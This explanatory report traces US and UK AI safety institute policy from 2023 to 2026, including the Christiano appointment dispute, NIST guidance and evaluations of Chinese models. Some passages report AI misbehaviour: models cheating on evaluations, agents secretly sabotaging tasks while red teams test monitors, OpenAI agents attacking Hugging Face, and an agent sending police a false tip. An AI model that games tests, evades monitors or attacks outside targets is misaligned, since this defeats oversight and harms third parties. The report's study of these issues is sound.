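Industry groups also pay for direct contact with congressional staff. *AI Lobbyists Are Flying Congressional Staffers Around the Country on Luxury Trips* (Sludge, 2026) describes how a nonprofit with many AI lobbyists among its members paid for staff to visit AI companies in San Francisco, Los Angeles, New York and London. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reports that a dozen aides flew to Austin on a similar trip, where they met executives and lobbyists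 from Google, Nvidia and other companies that wanted Congress to override state AI rules. As with the fellowships, this contact does not prove that a company changed a bill.

In May 2026, Trump backed away from signing an executive order on AI after Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, pressed him not to sign, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026).

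## What was the dispute over Paul Christiano's appointment at NIST?

In the US institute's first six months, two complaints arose about how NIST was setting it up. In December 2023, members of Congress objected to a planned research grant, reportedly to RAND. In March 2024, anonymous sources said that NIST staff were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano, a computer scientist known for giving even odds of "doom" from AI. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo appointed him the next month. There is much better evidence for the complaint about the grant than for the one about Christiano's appointment.

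### The planned grant

On 14 December 2023, three Republicans and three Democrats on the House Science Committee, including its Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio. According to *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2023), they wanted NIST to award money for AI safety research transparently and to hold the recipients to normal scientific standards. They complained that findings in the field were "often self-referential" and that researchers disagreed about its definitions and scope. They also warned that good tests for language models could take years to develop.

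The letter did not name the groups that NIST meant to fund. *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* identified RAND as one of them, citing two unnamed people, an AI researcher and a policy professional at a major technology company. The letter's footnotes did cite a RAND report on biosecurity as an example of work that had not gone through academic peer review.

The account of NIST's procedure is firmer because Lucas's spokesperson, Heather Vaughan, gave it under her own name. She said that NIST staff told the committee on 2 November, three days after President Biden signed his executive order on AI, that they intended to fund two outside groups. There was no apparent competition or public notice. NIST did not mention the plan at a public listening session on 17 November or at a briefing for congressional staff on 11 December. After the letter, NIST said that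 it was "exploring options for a competitive process" and had decided nothing. It would not say whether its staff had named RAND to the committee.

Haste could explain the plan just as well as sympathy for RAND's views. The order had given NIST a lot of new work, and the agency was short of money. RAND had also helped with the order, so officials would naturally have thought of it. That familiarity is one reason an open competition mattered.

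The letter's signatories were not trying to stop the institute. In February 2024, three of them, Haley Stevens, Jay Obernolte and Lofgren, asked for an extra $10 million to establish it, according to *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (Office of Rep. Haley Stevens, 2024).

### The report of a staff revolt

The technology news site VentureBeat reported in March 2024 that NIST staff and scientists had threatened to resign over Christiano's expected appointment. It cited at least two anonymous sources "with direct knowledge of the situation". According to the article, employees feared that his ties to effective altruism and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity. One source alleged that the agency had rushed him through the hiring process without anyone knowing until that day. The article added that the appointment "was said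 to come directly" from Raimondo, but did not make clear who had said so.

VentureBeat did not say how many people had threatened to leave or whether its sources worked at NIST. Its two sources could have been observers of a widespread revolt or just two unhappy employees. VentureBeat had asked Raimondo, Christiano and the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, for comment but had not received replies when it published.

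### The people Raimondo chose

On 16 April 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced Paul Christiano's appointment as head of AI safety. He would design and run tests of frontier models, especially for capabilities that matter to national security. He would also advise on how to conduct such tests and reduce the risks from these models, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

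Christiano had unusually relevant experience. At OpenAI he ran the team that worked on aligning language models, and he pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to produce the kinds of answers that people judge to be better. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that looks for ways to keep AI systems aligned with human interests. He also launched a project to test companies' models from the outside, which became METR.

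Raimondo named four other leaders the same day, and they came from quite different fields:

- Adam Russell, chief vision officer, is an anthropologist who had managed research programmes for the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. He had also studied forecasting and how people work with AI.
- Rob Reich, senior adviser, is a Stanford political scientist with a doctorate in the philosophy of education. His job was to bring in the views of civil society groups.
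- Mark Latonero, head of international engagement, had advised the United Nations human rights office and worked on NIST's framework for managing AI risks.
- Mara Quintero Campbell, acting chief operating officer, is a lawyer who had managed operations at another Commerce Department agency.

They joined Elham Tabassi, the chief technology officer, and Kelly, whom the South China Morning Post's *Head of US AI Safety Institute to leave as Trump shifts course* (2025) describes as a former White House aide. Of the five people whose careers the Commerce Department described, only Christiano had specialised in keeping advanced AI under control. These appointments do not look like an attempt to fill the institute with people who shared his outlook, although we cannot tell from a biography what someone believes about extinction. Christiano could still have had more influence than one post in seven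 suggests, because he was to design the tests.

### What "50 percent" meant

Most of the coverage focused on Christiano's prediction of a 50 percent chance that AI development could end in "doom". Ars Technica's report on the appointment, which NewsBlur reproduces, introduced him as known for that prediction. Slashdot's headline, *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*, also wrongly said he would run the institute, which was Kelly's job.

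The number came from a 2023 interview on the podcast *Bankless*. Christiano first estimated a 10 to 20 percent chance of an AI takeover in which "many" or "most" humans die, as Futurism quoted him. He then said, "overall, maybe you're getting more up to a 50-50 chance of doom", and placed this shortly after AI systems reach human level. The short version omitted the "maybe", the timing, and his much lower figure for the event that most readers would have in mind.

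Christiano separated these possibilities in a blog post. The table combines the totals that Ars Technica reported with the finer breakdown in *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model*. "Powerful AI" means AI that could make human labour obsolete.

| Event | Time span | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI systems that humans build take over | None given | 15% |
| Those systems do not take over, but they build smarter AI and a takeover follows later | None given | 7% |
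| Any AI takeover (the sum of the two rows above) | None given | 22% |
| Most humans die because of an AI takeover | Within 10 years of powerful AI | 11% |
| Most humans die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war | Within 10 years of powerful AI | 9% |
| Humanity has irreversibly messed up its future | Within 10 years of powerful AI | 46% |

The last row is the closest to "50 percent". AI takeover accounts for 22 percentage points of it, which is less than half, other mass deaths for 9, and other ways of ruining the future for the remaining 15. Christiano thought it quite possible that people would survive AI itself but that the rapid change it brought would soon cause some other disaster. None of the rows has a calendar date, and none is an estimate of extinction, since billions of people could still be alive after "most humans" had died.

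Christiano called the numbers guesses and wrote that only the 15 percent figure was really related to his day job. He did not recommend deferring even to that one. The press made his view sound simpler than it was, but he was much more worried than most of his field. His estimate for takeover alone was more than four times the median answer in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, although the questions differ.

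Christiano has since become more worried about the near future. Speaking as a private citizen in a November 2026 interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he put the risk of AI taking over within the following year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent.

### Could he test models fairly?

Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher who works on discrimination and other present harms, accused Christiano of having "pulled random numbers" for an apocalyptic prediction. Others feared that his appointment would encourage unscientific thinking at NIST. A tester who expects disaster may see danger in an ambiguous result, or keep searching until they find something alarming. One Slashdot reader worried about an appointee who would overestimate what AI can do and regulate too much. Another replied that a paranoid gatekeeper was better than one who assumes everything is friendly.

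Christiano's earlier work offers a small test of whether his fears about AI distort his judgement. In 2023 the Alignment Research Center, which he founded, tested whether GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, could replicate autonomously, an ability that would make a model harder to shut down. The center found GPT-4 "ineffective" at this, so Christiano's fears did not lead it to report a danger that wasn't there. But this was probably an easy call, and a borderline model would have tested his judgement better.

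Christiano also distinguished the risk AI posed at the time from the risk he expected it to pose eventually. Before his appointment, he wrote that companies could defensibly continue developing AI if they had a good enough plan for detecting and reacting to rising risk. He favoured "responsible scaling policies", under which a company commits to stronger protections as its models become more dangerous, and he also wanted regulation.

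Those policy views could matter more in his job than his estimate of the probability of doom. A responsible scaling policy needs tests that show when a model has become too dangerous, and Christiano would design such tests for the government. He might have been tempted to design them around a policy he already supported. But Biden had already ordered NIST to work on such dangers, so another head of AI safety would have had much the same assignment.

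### Can a measurement agency study hypothetical risks?

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, blamed the order more than the appointment. She told Ars Technica that the underlying problem was that the order had directed NIST "to worry about these fantasy scenarios". In her view, talk of AI safety distracts from what people do with technology by focusing on what the technology might do by itself.

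The House letter had already led others to ask whether this work counted as measurement. The unnamed policy professional who linked RAND to the grant said that people worried about existential risk had no benchmarks. Rumman Chowdhury, co-founder of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, thought Congress was starting to notice ideological perspectives "wrapped up in scientific language". She argued that whoever decides what is most important to measure also influences what AI governance will mean.

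Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, saw both sides of the dispute. He told VentureBeat that the order required NIST to work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for that work. In a post on X, he wrote that a quick hire would be worth celebrating because the order's deadlines were so tight. Christiano's degrees are in mathematics and computer science, so he could test models well but would need biologists and chemists to judge whether the models' answers were dangerous.

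But Kaushik understood why NIST's scientists might be apprehensive. The agency was used to methodical, well-grounded research, he said, and a programme to evaluate hypothetical risks from general-purpose models was "uncharted territory". He wanted the department's leaders to make sure that appointments fit the agency's mission and methods. If an appointment would drive away NIST's best scientists, he hoped that Raimondo would weigh that loss and reconsider.

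Christiano's official duties, as announced, partly answer this objection because they involve the kind of thing NIST can measure, such as whether a model helps a novice with a dangerous experiment or copies itself to another computer. NIST cannot measure the probability that AI will take over the world. It would go beyond measurement if it treated a high score on such a test as proof that catastrophe was likely, because that conclusion depends on the disputed forecasts.

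### What nobody confirmed

After the April announcement, Ars Technica looked for public statements from NIST staff who might be considering leaving and found none. It could not find out whether anyone had resigned, because the Commerce Department does not comment on its staffing. Neither Ars Technica nor VentureBeat named an employee who had complained, and neither cited a formal complaint or an inspector general's finding.

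VentureBeat may still have been right despite this silence. Government scientists may hesitate to publicly criticise a cabinet secretary's choice, and people who threaten to resign often stay. But only anonymous sources have ever supported the central claim. Later departures are weak evidence for it, because both officials stayed for more than eight months after the appointment. Locascio left at the start of 2025 to run the American National Standards Institute, and Kelly announced her exit that February, according to Fortune (2025).

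The official announcement partly supports one of VentureBeat's claims, because Raimondo did name Christiano herself. But she named the other four in the same announcement, so this was not special treatment. The announcement omits how she found the five, whether the department advertised the posts, and which other candidates it considered.

### Government adviser and OpenAI director

Christiano kept a government role after President Trump took office. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, announced that he was joining its board and would be a nonvoting observer on the company's board. He would also sit on the committee that oversees safety and security throughout OpenAI. The foundation said he had worked under both administrations on evaluating frontier models and on ways to reduce their risks.

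Accounts differ on Christiano's government role when he joined the board. The foundation called him a current senior tech adviser at CAISI, as the US institute was then known. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) used the past tense. Financial News (2026) reported that he had left CAISI but was still advising a government safety office under the Commerce Department. His title had changed, so he had evidently stopped being head of AI safety by then, but none of these accounts gives a date. He was probably still a government adviser when he joined the board.

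That created a direct conflict of interest, because the US institute evaluates models from OpenAI and its competitors. The foundation said that Christiano would recuse himself from all OpenAI-related matters and from all model evaluations. The second recusal matters because an OpenAI director who tested rivals' models could help or hurt those companies. It also took him out of the work Raimondo had originally hired him to do. The administration was stricter about company ties when it pushed out Collin Burns, CAISI's head, after four days over his links to Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*.

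Less is known about how the department handled his earlier ties to OpenAI. The 2024 announcement listed his work there but mentioned no recusal. There may still have been one, since agencies don't usually describe ethics arrangements in press releases.

Some people who shared his worries also disliked the move. An AI safety researcher, commenting on *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, wrote that affiliation with OpenAI had led researchers in the field, including Christiano, to behave in "low-integrity ways". Financial News mentioned a different suspicion, that AI companies recruit people from government and academia to influence regulation.

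### Did NIST break its own rules?

The procedural case against the appointment rests on one anonymous source, who said that the agency had rushed and hidden it. Rapid hiring is not a breach if the agency uses a lawful route, and the order's deadlines gave NIST a reason to hurry unrelated to Christiano's beliefs. To show that concern about extinction caused a breach, a critic would need the vacancy notice, if there was one, the legal authority for the hire and the dates of each step, and would need to compare them with the same records for Russell, Reich and the others. Without those records, nobody can prove the charge or clear the department.

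The grant is more serious. A named congressional official described a plan to fund two groups without apparent competition, and NIST did not publicly deny it. Agencies can sometimes award money without competition, so the plan may not have broken a rule, but it fell short of the openness that both parties on the committee expected. NIST did not say it was considering a competitive process until Congress complained. Nothing on the public record shows that officials avoided competition out of fear of extinction rather than for lack of time and money.

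## What did the US and UK institutes test and write standards for?

RAND contributed to President Biden's executive order on AI, and Paul Christiano took charge of AI safety at the US institute. If their fear of an AI takeover shaped policy, it should show in what the government told companies to report, what NIST wrote and what the testers measured.

Most of this work concerns misuse, loss of control or present harms. Misuse means deliberately using AI for cyberattacks or for biological, chemical and similar weapons. AI-generated sexual images of children are hard to place, because NIST calls them misuse but people already make them, which puts them closer to the present harms than to a hypothetical bioweapon.

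### What Biden ordered in October 2023

In *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), Biden set out eight principles for AI policy. One is that AI must be safe and secure, and under it he named biotechnology, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure among the most pressing security risks. The other seven concern workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, innovation, the government's own use of AI and American leadership abroad. As reasons for acting, he listed fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs, weaker competition and threats to national security, but not extinction.

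Biden gave NIST 270 days to write guidelines for developing AI safely, including a generative AI companion to its existing risk framework. NIST also had to begin work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities, "such as in the areas of cybersecurity and biosecurity", and write guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. The Energy Department had to build tools to check whether a model's answers could help create nuclear, biological or chemical threats. It had to design them for "near-term extrapolations" of what AI could do.

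The order mentions loss of control in two places. The first is its definition of a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, general-purpose model that could perform well at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health, such as helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, or evading human control through deception or obfuscation. The second is a reporting requirement that applied until NIST had written its red-teaming guidelines. Companies had to disclose any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy or spread itself.

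Biden's order gave most of the work on present harms to departments outside NIST. The Labor Department had to advise employers on job losses and workplace surveillance, and make clear that those who monitor staff with AI must still pay them for every hour worked. The attorney general had to report on AI in sentencing, parole and predictive policing. The housing department had to issue guidance on software that screens tenants, and the health department had to plan for people to appeal to a human reviewer when an automated system denied them benefits.

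### How the reporting threshold worked

Biden used the Defense Production Act, which lets presidents direct industry for national defence, to make companies report on potentially dangerous models. Nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do before it is trained, so he used the amount of computation in its training as a stand-in for danger. Until the Commerce Department chose a better rule, companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

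A company can estimate this total in advance by multiplying the speed of its computers by the time it plans to run them. Biden also required reports on any cluster of linked machines in one data centre that could perform 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. If it averaged, for example, 40 percent of full speed, it would take about 29 days.

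A company above the threshold had to tell the government what it was training or planned to train, who held the model's weights (the numbers that help determine its answers), and how it protected them from theft. It also had to share its safety test results, but it did not need permission to train the model.

Computation is a crude measure of danger, because a small model trained for a single purpose may be more dangerous than a much larger one. In its later guidance on misuse, the US institute conceded that computing power and model size have an uncertain relationship to what a model can do. The threshold fits the extinction argument, since people who make that argument expect the most capable systems to be the most dangerous. An official who had never heard the argument could also use the threshold for early warning of new hacking tools.

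President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. This withdrew the instruction to collect these reports and Biden's directions on workers and civil rights.

### The guidance NIST wrote

NIST's editorial board approved the companion on generative AI, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (NIST AI 600-1), on 25 July 2024, one day before Biden's deadline. The document describes 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. Only two involve misuse for weapons or attacks: easier access to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and easier hacking.

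Nine of the others are present harms: confident falsehoods, violent or hateful content, loss of privacy, environmental damage, bias, unhealthy reliance on AI, disinformation, breaches of intellectual property, and abusive sexual images. The last of the 12 is the use of outside data and software that nobody can properly trace.

The list does not include loss of control. NIST explained that it chose risks for which there was already evidence, and that speculative risks from more advanced systems "are not considered". It was cautious even in its claims about weapons, citing research in which language models gave would-be attackers minimal help beyond what a search engine offered, and noting that making a chemical or biological agent still takes expertise, materials and equipment. Emily Bender had complained that Biden's order directed NIST to worry about fantasy scenarios, but this document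 gives little support for that complaint.

The US institute wrote separate guidance on misuse, NIST AI 800-1. It published a first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025, after more than 70 experts had commented, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The second draft added long appendices on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons.

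The second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), sets out seven voluntary objectives for developers: to identify possible misuse, plan for it, protect the model from theft, measure the risk, reduce it before release, watch for misuse afterwards and disclose what they have done.

Developers are supposed to measure marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what attackers could already do. A model that repeats instructions a student could find in a library adds little, while one that corrects the student's failed experiment may add a lot, though the student still needs a laboratory and a way to spread the result. The institute also warns that inexpensive early tests may suggest a dangerous capability that more realistic tests do not confirm, which is a useful safeguard against testers who expect to find danger.

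The draft covers only deliberate misuse and excludes accidental harms to public safety. It quotes Biden's definition of a dual-use model, including the part about evading human control, but the guidance would not cover a system that deceived its operators without being told to. The institute wrote this detailed advice for developers in the months after it hired Christiano and left out the AI takeover he feared, though it may have meant to address that danger elsewhere.

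### Testing models before release

On 29 August 2024 the US institute announced memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic that would give it access to their major new models before and after public release. The memoranda also covered joint research on measuring and reducing risks, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. In *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*, Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, had already committed the two institutes to testing models together, sharing access to them and exchanging staff.

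In late 2024 the institutes published joint tests of two models that the companies had given them before release, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Both tests covered biology, cyber ability, and software and AI development. Software and AI development matters for loss of control because a system that can do AI research might help build its own successor. But many companies want to know how well a model writes software simply because they might buy the model.

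OpenAI and Anthropic, whose heads had both signed the extinction statement, were willing partners. But working with developers did not depend on having a president who shared their fear of extinction. Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan gave the US institute the task of working with leading American developers, according to NIST's list of the institute's work.

### From safety to competition with China

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, re-established the US institute as CAISI. By March 2026 it had five priorities, set out in a briefing by NIST (2026): helping AI spread through the American economy, encouraging other countries to use American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting the secure use of American AI and protecting that AI from adversaries. The list mentions neither loss of control nor discrimination.

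The institute's evaluations of Chinese models fit these priorities. In 2025 it found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The institute compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports that the Chinese models repeated inaccurate Communist Party narratives four times more often. A government tester can reasonably study security and propaganda, but reporting on cost and popularity, which are not dangers, helps American companies sell their products.

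The institute tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. That figure reduces many abilities to one number, so a model could be eight months behind on average but much closer in a skill that matters for security.

To measure the general ability of GLM-5.2, made by the Beijing company Z.ai, CAISI used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. According to NIST (2026), each additional 400 points on the resulting scale multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model 200 points ahead has about a 76 percent chance, and one 400 points ahead has about 91 percent.

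The institute also tested how well GLM-5.2 resists agent hijacking and jailbreaking. Hijackers hide instructions in something an agent will read, such as a web page, while jailbreakers word requests so that the model ignores its safety training. GLM-5.2 appeared potentially more resistant to both than other Chinese models that anyone can download. This resistance offers limited protection, because people who run such a model on their own computers can get around its safeguards.

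Much of the institute's other work in this period was on testing methods. It drafted NIST AI 800-2, which ExecutiveGov describes as guidance on designing, running and applying automated benchmarks for language models. NIST AI 800-3 covers the statistics behind test results. People who take extinction risk seriously and people who doubt it both need these methods, because neither group can learn much from a badly designed test.

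Under its newest name, CAISSI, the institute later published a document on preparing for and responding to incidents during "super intelligence" training and evaluation, although Associated Press reported in November that the institute had stopped publishing its research. The subject is closely related to loss of control, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. Trump's officials evidently could see a reason for such advice without accepting warnings of extinction.

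### Britain's taskforce, summit and institute

Fear of extinction played a clearer part in creating the UK institute. In June 2023 Sunak's government appointed Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI companies, to chair the taskforce that became the Frontier AI Taskforce. Two months earlier, in the Financial Times essay "We must slow down the race to God-like AI", Hogarth had warned that such a system could make humanity obsolete or destroy it. The government gave him £100 million to build a team that could test the companies' models.

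In November 2023 Sunak held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration also mentioned bias and privacy. Its warning of catastrophic harm reflected the worries of people like Hogarth but did not commit any government to a forecast of extinction. Sunak's taskforce became the UK institute that month, and the Biden administration announced a US institute at the summit.

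The UK institute's work was more practical than Hogarth's essay might suggest. The institute (UK AISI) lists tests of cyber, chemical and biological misuse, of autonomous capabilities and of safeguards. It also researches basic safety and society's resilience. Of these, autonomous capabilities matter most to the extinction argument, because a system that can carry out long tasks unaided would be harder to control. The same capabilities are also useful to people who want an agent to do a day's work.

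UK AISI tested more than 30 models in its first two years but shared the results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The full *Frontier AI Trends Report* was its first public analysis of the trends across those tests. Outsiders therefore cannot judge the institute's early work from its publications alone. It may have looked harder for signs of loss of control than the public record suggests, or spent nearly all its time on hacking.

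The UK institute's subject narrowed when its name changed from Safety to Security in February 2025. *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025) reported that the government had explicitly said the institute would no longer focus on societal issues such as bias and disinformation. In 2023, Sunak had promised that it would examine risks ranging from those harms to the most extreme dangers. Keir Starmer's government, which had since replaced Sunak's, dropped the part of that promise that covered harms people were already suffering.

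The group of national institutes that first met in San Francisco in 2024 also dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In its review of 2025, UK AISI presented the new name as a sign of commitment to rigorous evidence. In the same review, it announced a research partnership with Google DeepMind and quoted the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service.

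The UK institute has far more money than its American counterpart. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) gives the US institute's allocation as $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget, which implies a British budget of roughly $80 million.

Some of this money pays for work on unsanctioned actions by AI. In July 2026, UK AISI published findings on models that cheat during evaluations by getting a good score in a way the testers did not intend. It also described how its Control Red Team attacks the monitors that companies run inside their own systems to catch misbehaving AI. If a monitor misses an agent secretly sabotaging its task during a test, the company can fix the monitor before a real agent does the same. Carlsmith's argument depends partly on whether people can notice and correct such behaviour, so these tests are more directly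 relevant to it than tests of biological knowledge.

### How much of the work concerned loss of control?

The table shows how many subjects officials named in each document or set of tests. The last column covers subjects that fit several groups or concern something else, such as competition or measurement.

| Work | Subjects counted | Misuse | Loss of control | Present harms | Mixed or other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
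| Executive Order 14110 | 8 principles | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Executive Order 14110 | 3 examples in the definition of a dual-use model | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Executive Order 14110 | 4 subjects of companies' early test reports | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| NIST AI 600-1 | 12 risks | 2 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| NIST AI 800-1, second draft | 3 examples of misuse | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| US evaluations of DeepSeek (2025), DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 | 4 evaluations | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
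| UK institute's description of its work | 7 areas of testing and research | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| UK institute's posts, late July 2026 | 4 posts | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Loss of control accounts for 5 of the 45 subjects, or 11 percent. This share doesn't measure effort, because one entry may represent a sentence in an order and another may represent months of testing. The counts also depend on judgement. For example, the UK institute's research on resilience is in the last column because it might help people withstand either disinformation or a cyberattack.

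The US documents mention loss of control mainly where Biden asked companies for information, and hardly at all where NIST gave advice. The generative AI companion document deals mostly with present harms, but the evaluations of Chinese models and the British posts of July 2026 don't cover them. The British posts come from a few days, so they are better evidence of what the institute was doing that month than of what it does in a typical year.

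### Which of this would exist without the fear of extinction?

NIST AI 600-1 would almost certainly have been written without the fear of extinction. It accompanies a general framework that NIST published in January 2023, four months before the extinction statement, and its list of risks leaves out extinction. Civil-rights lawyers and unions had their own reasons to want the sections of Biden's executive order on discrimination and work. Competition with China is enough to explain the evaluations of Chinese models.

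Cyber tests would also exist without the extinction forecast. In June 2026 Trump ordered the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to create a classified process for measuring advanced models' cyber ability, according to the Office of Senator Budd (2026). Trump dismisses warnings about AI as a hoax, so he presumably didn't order this to prevent human extinction. It is slightly less clear that chemical and biological tests would exist. Open Philanthropy paid for some of the research that drew officials' attention to biological risks, and without it governments might have started testing later or spent less. But defence ministries worried about biological weapons long before language models existed, and the US institute still has to test for them.

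It is unclear whether the computing threshold depended on fear of existential risk. National-security officials without that fear could have wanted it, but the people who most wanted government to monitor the largest training runs included RAND staff who feared existential risk. When Trump returned to early access in 2026, he made it voluntary. This is some evidence that concern about cyber risk alone was not enough to make reporting compulsory, though his general dislike of regulation could also explain the difference.

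Without forecasts of extinction, governments probably would not have asked in 2023 whether models could copy themselves or escape human control. There had been few real incidents to investigate, and these questions came largely from people who had thought about AI takeover. Britain probably would not have built such a large testing body so early, either. Sunak read the extinction statement aloud when he announced the body, and he had put a man who feared AI could destroy humanity in charge of its predecessor.

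By late 2026, attacks by AI agents had given governments ordinary security reasons to study such questions. Testers have to catch cheating in any case, because a score obtained by cheating doesn't measure a model's ability. The fear of extinction probably led governments to study loss of control several years before events would have forced them to.

### Social harms and the cyber tests of 2026

Critics argue that an agenda built around safety and national security makes social harms harder to see. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute in New York, told Associated Press that Trump's administration was treating model safety as a matter for secrecy and executive discretion. He thinks this overshadows the risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. A government that has no test for biased hiring software will have few results to show ministers who ask whether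 it is a problem.

The critics' best evidence is the change to the British institute's remit. The government kept the tests for weapons, hacking and autonomous systems and dropped the work on bias and disinformation. But it did so while replacing "safety" with "security", and Toh also blames the national-security framing rather than a belief in extinction risk. Officials in both cases gave social harms a lower rank, but neither case shows that they did so because they worried about extinction, and the US administration that narrowed the agenda rejects that worry.

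A testing institute does not have to cover every harm, because other agencies can enforce laws on discrimination and consumer protection. Biden's order divided the work this way, but Trump revoked the directions to the other agencies too. Britain's institute was never a regulator, so changing its remit did not remove anyone's rights. However, ministers lost a technical team that could have helped regulators enforce those rights.

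The case for the misuse tests is that they were useful when models became much better at hacking. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to let anyone download it by 27 July. Once people have copies of a model, nobody can recall them. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 between those dates, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that it performed significantly below the newest models with strong cyber skills. Banks and hospitals could conclude that the download would not suddenly give every criminal the best hacking tool available. Without the institutes, they would have had to rely on Moonshot's own claims or wait for attacks.

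Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, made a similar case in June 2026, after reports that the White House had told the US institute to stop publishing its findings. He wrote that the institute's public tests helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models and gave other researchers something to build on. He supported the NSA's role but wanted the institute to continue alongside it. His argument was about security and American leadership rather than extinction.

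These tests only measure what a model can do when someone asks. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability when they attacked Hugging Face, so it already knew they could hack, but it did not foresee that they would attack a company outside the test. Misuse tests therefore helped governments compare Chinese and American models in 2026, but offered much less protection against agents that chose their own targets.

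Tests of how agents behave are still primitive. Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that there is no standard way to check whether an agent acts safely in the real world, even when it only books a flight. Earlier methods checked whether the final booking was correct, so an agent could pass despite making a serious mistake along the way. To catch such mistakes, testers would have to examine every step. An AI agent recently sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Tests for hacking skill, biological knowledge or biased answers would not have revealed that risk.

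## What happened when critics of extinction concern ran US policy?

Donald Trump's return to the presidency in January 2025 offers a rough test of the claim that fear of extinction by AI had been distorting policy. His administration included outspoken critics of people with that fear, and he revoked the executive order that some of the people they criticised had helped to shape. If the claim was right, AI governance should have improved or present harms should have gained attention once the fear lost favour.

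By the end of 2026, there was little sign of either. The US institute had lost leaders and influence, and the administration had cut back federal work on discrimination. Some of the earlier concern about loss of control had also returned under other names.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's executive order on AI |
| June 2025 | The AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI |
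| July 2025 | The White House publishes its AI Action Plan |
| April 2026 | Collin Burns loses the top job at CAISI after about four days, and Chris Fall replaces him |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump orders a voluntary system for testing frontier models before release |
| 9 June 2026 | The Wall Street Journal reports that officials have told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments |
| 12 June 2026 | The government puts export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, then lifts them almost three weeks later |
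| 20 July 2026 | The Commerce Department confirms Fall's resignation |
| 29 September 2026 | Six companies sign a voluntary safety accord at the White House |
| Autumn 2026 | CAISI becomes CAISSI |
| 4 October 2026 | Trump names the head of a new Super Intelligence Force |
| 12 October 2026 | The Information reports a plan to move three CAISSI officials to the White House |
| 8 November 2026 | Associated Press reports that CAISSI officials now answer informally to a White House office |
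| 3 December 2026 | The accord's signatories agree on their first deadlines |

### The turn against "doomers"

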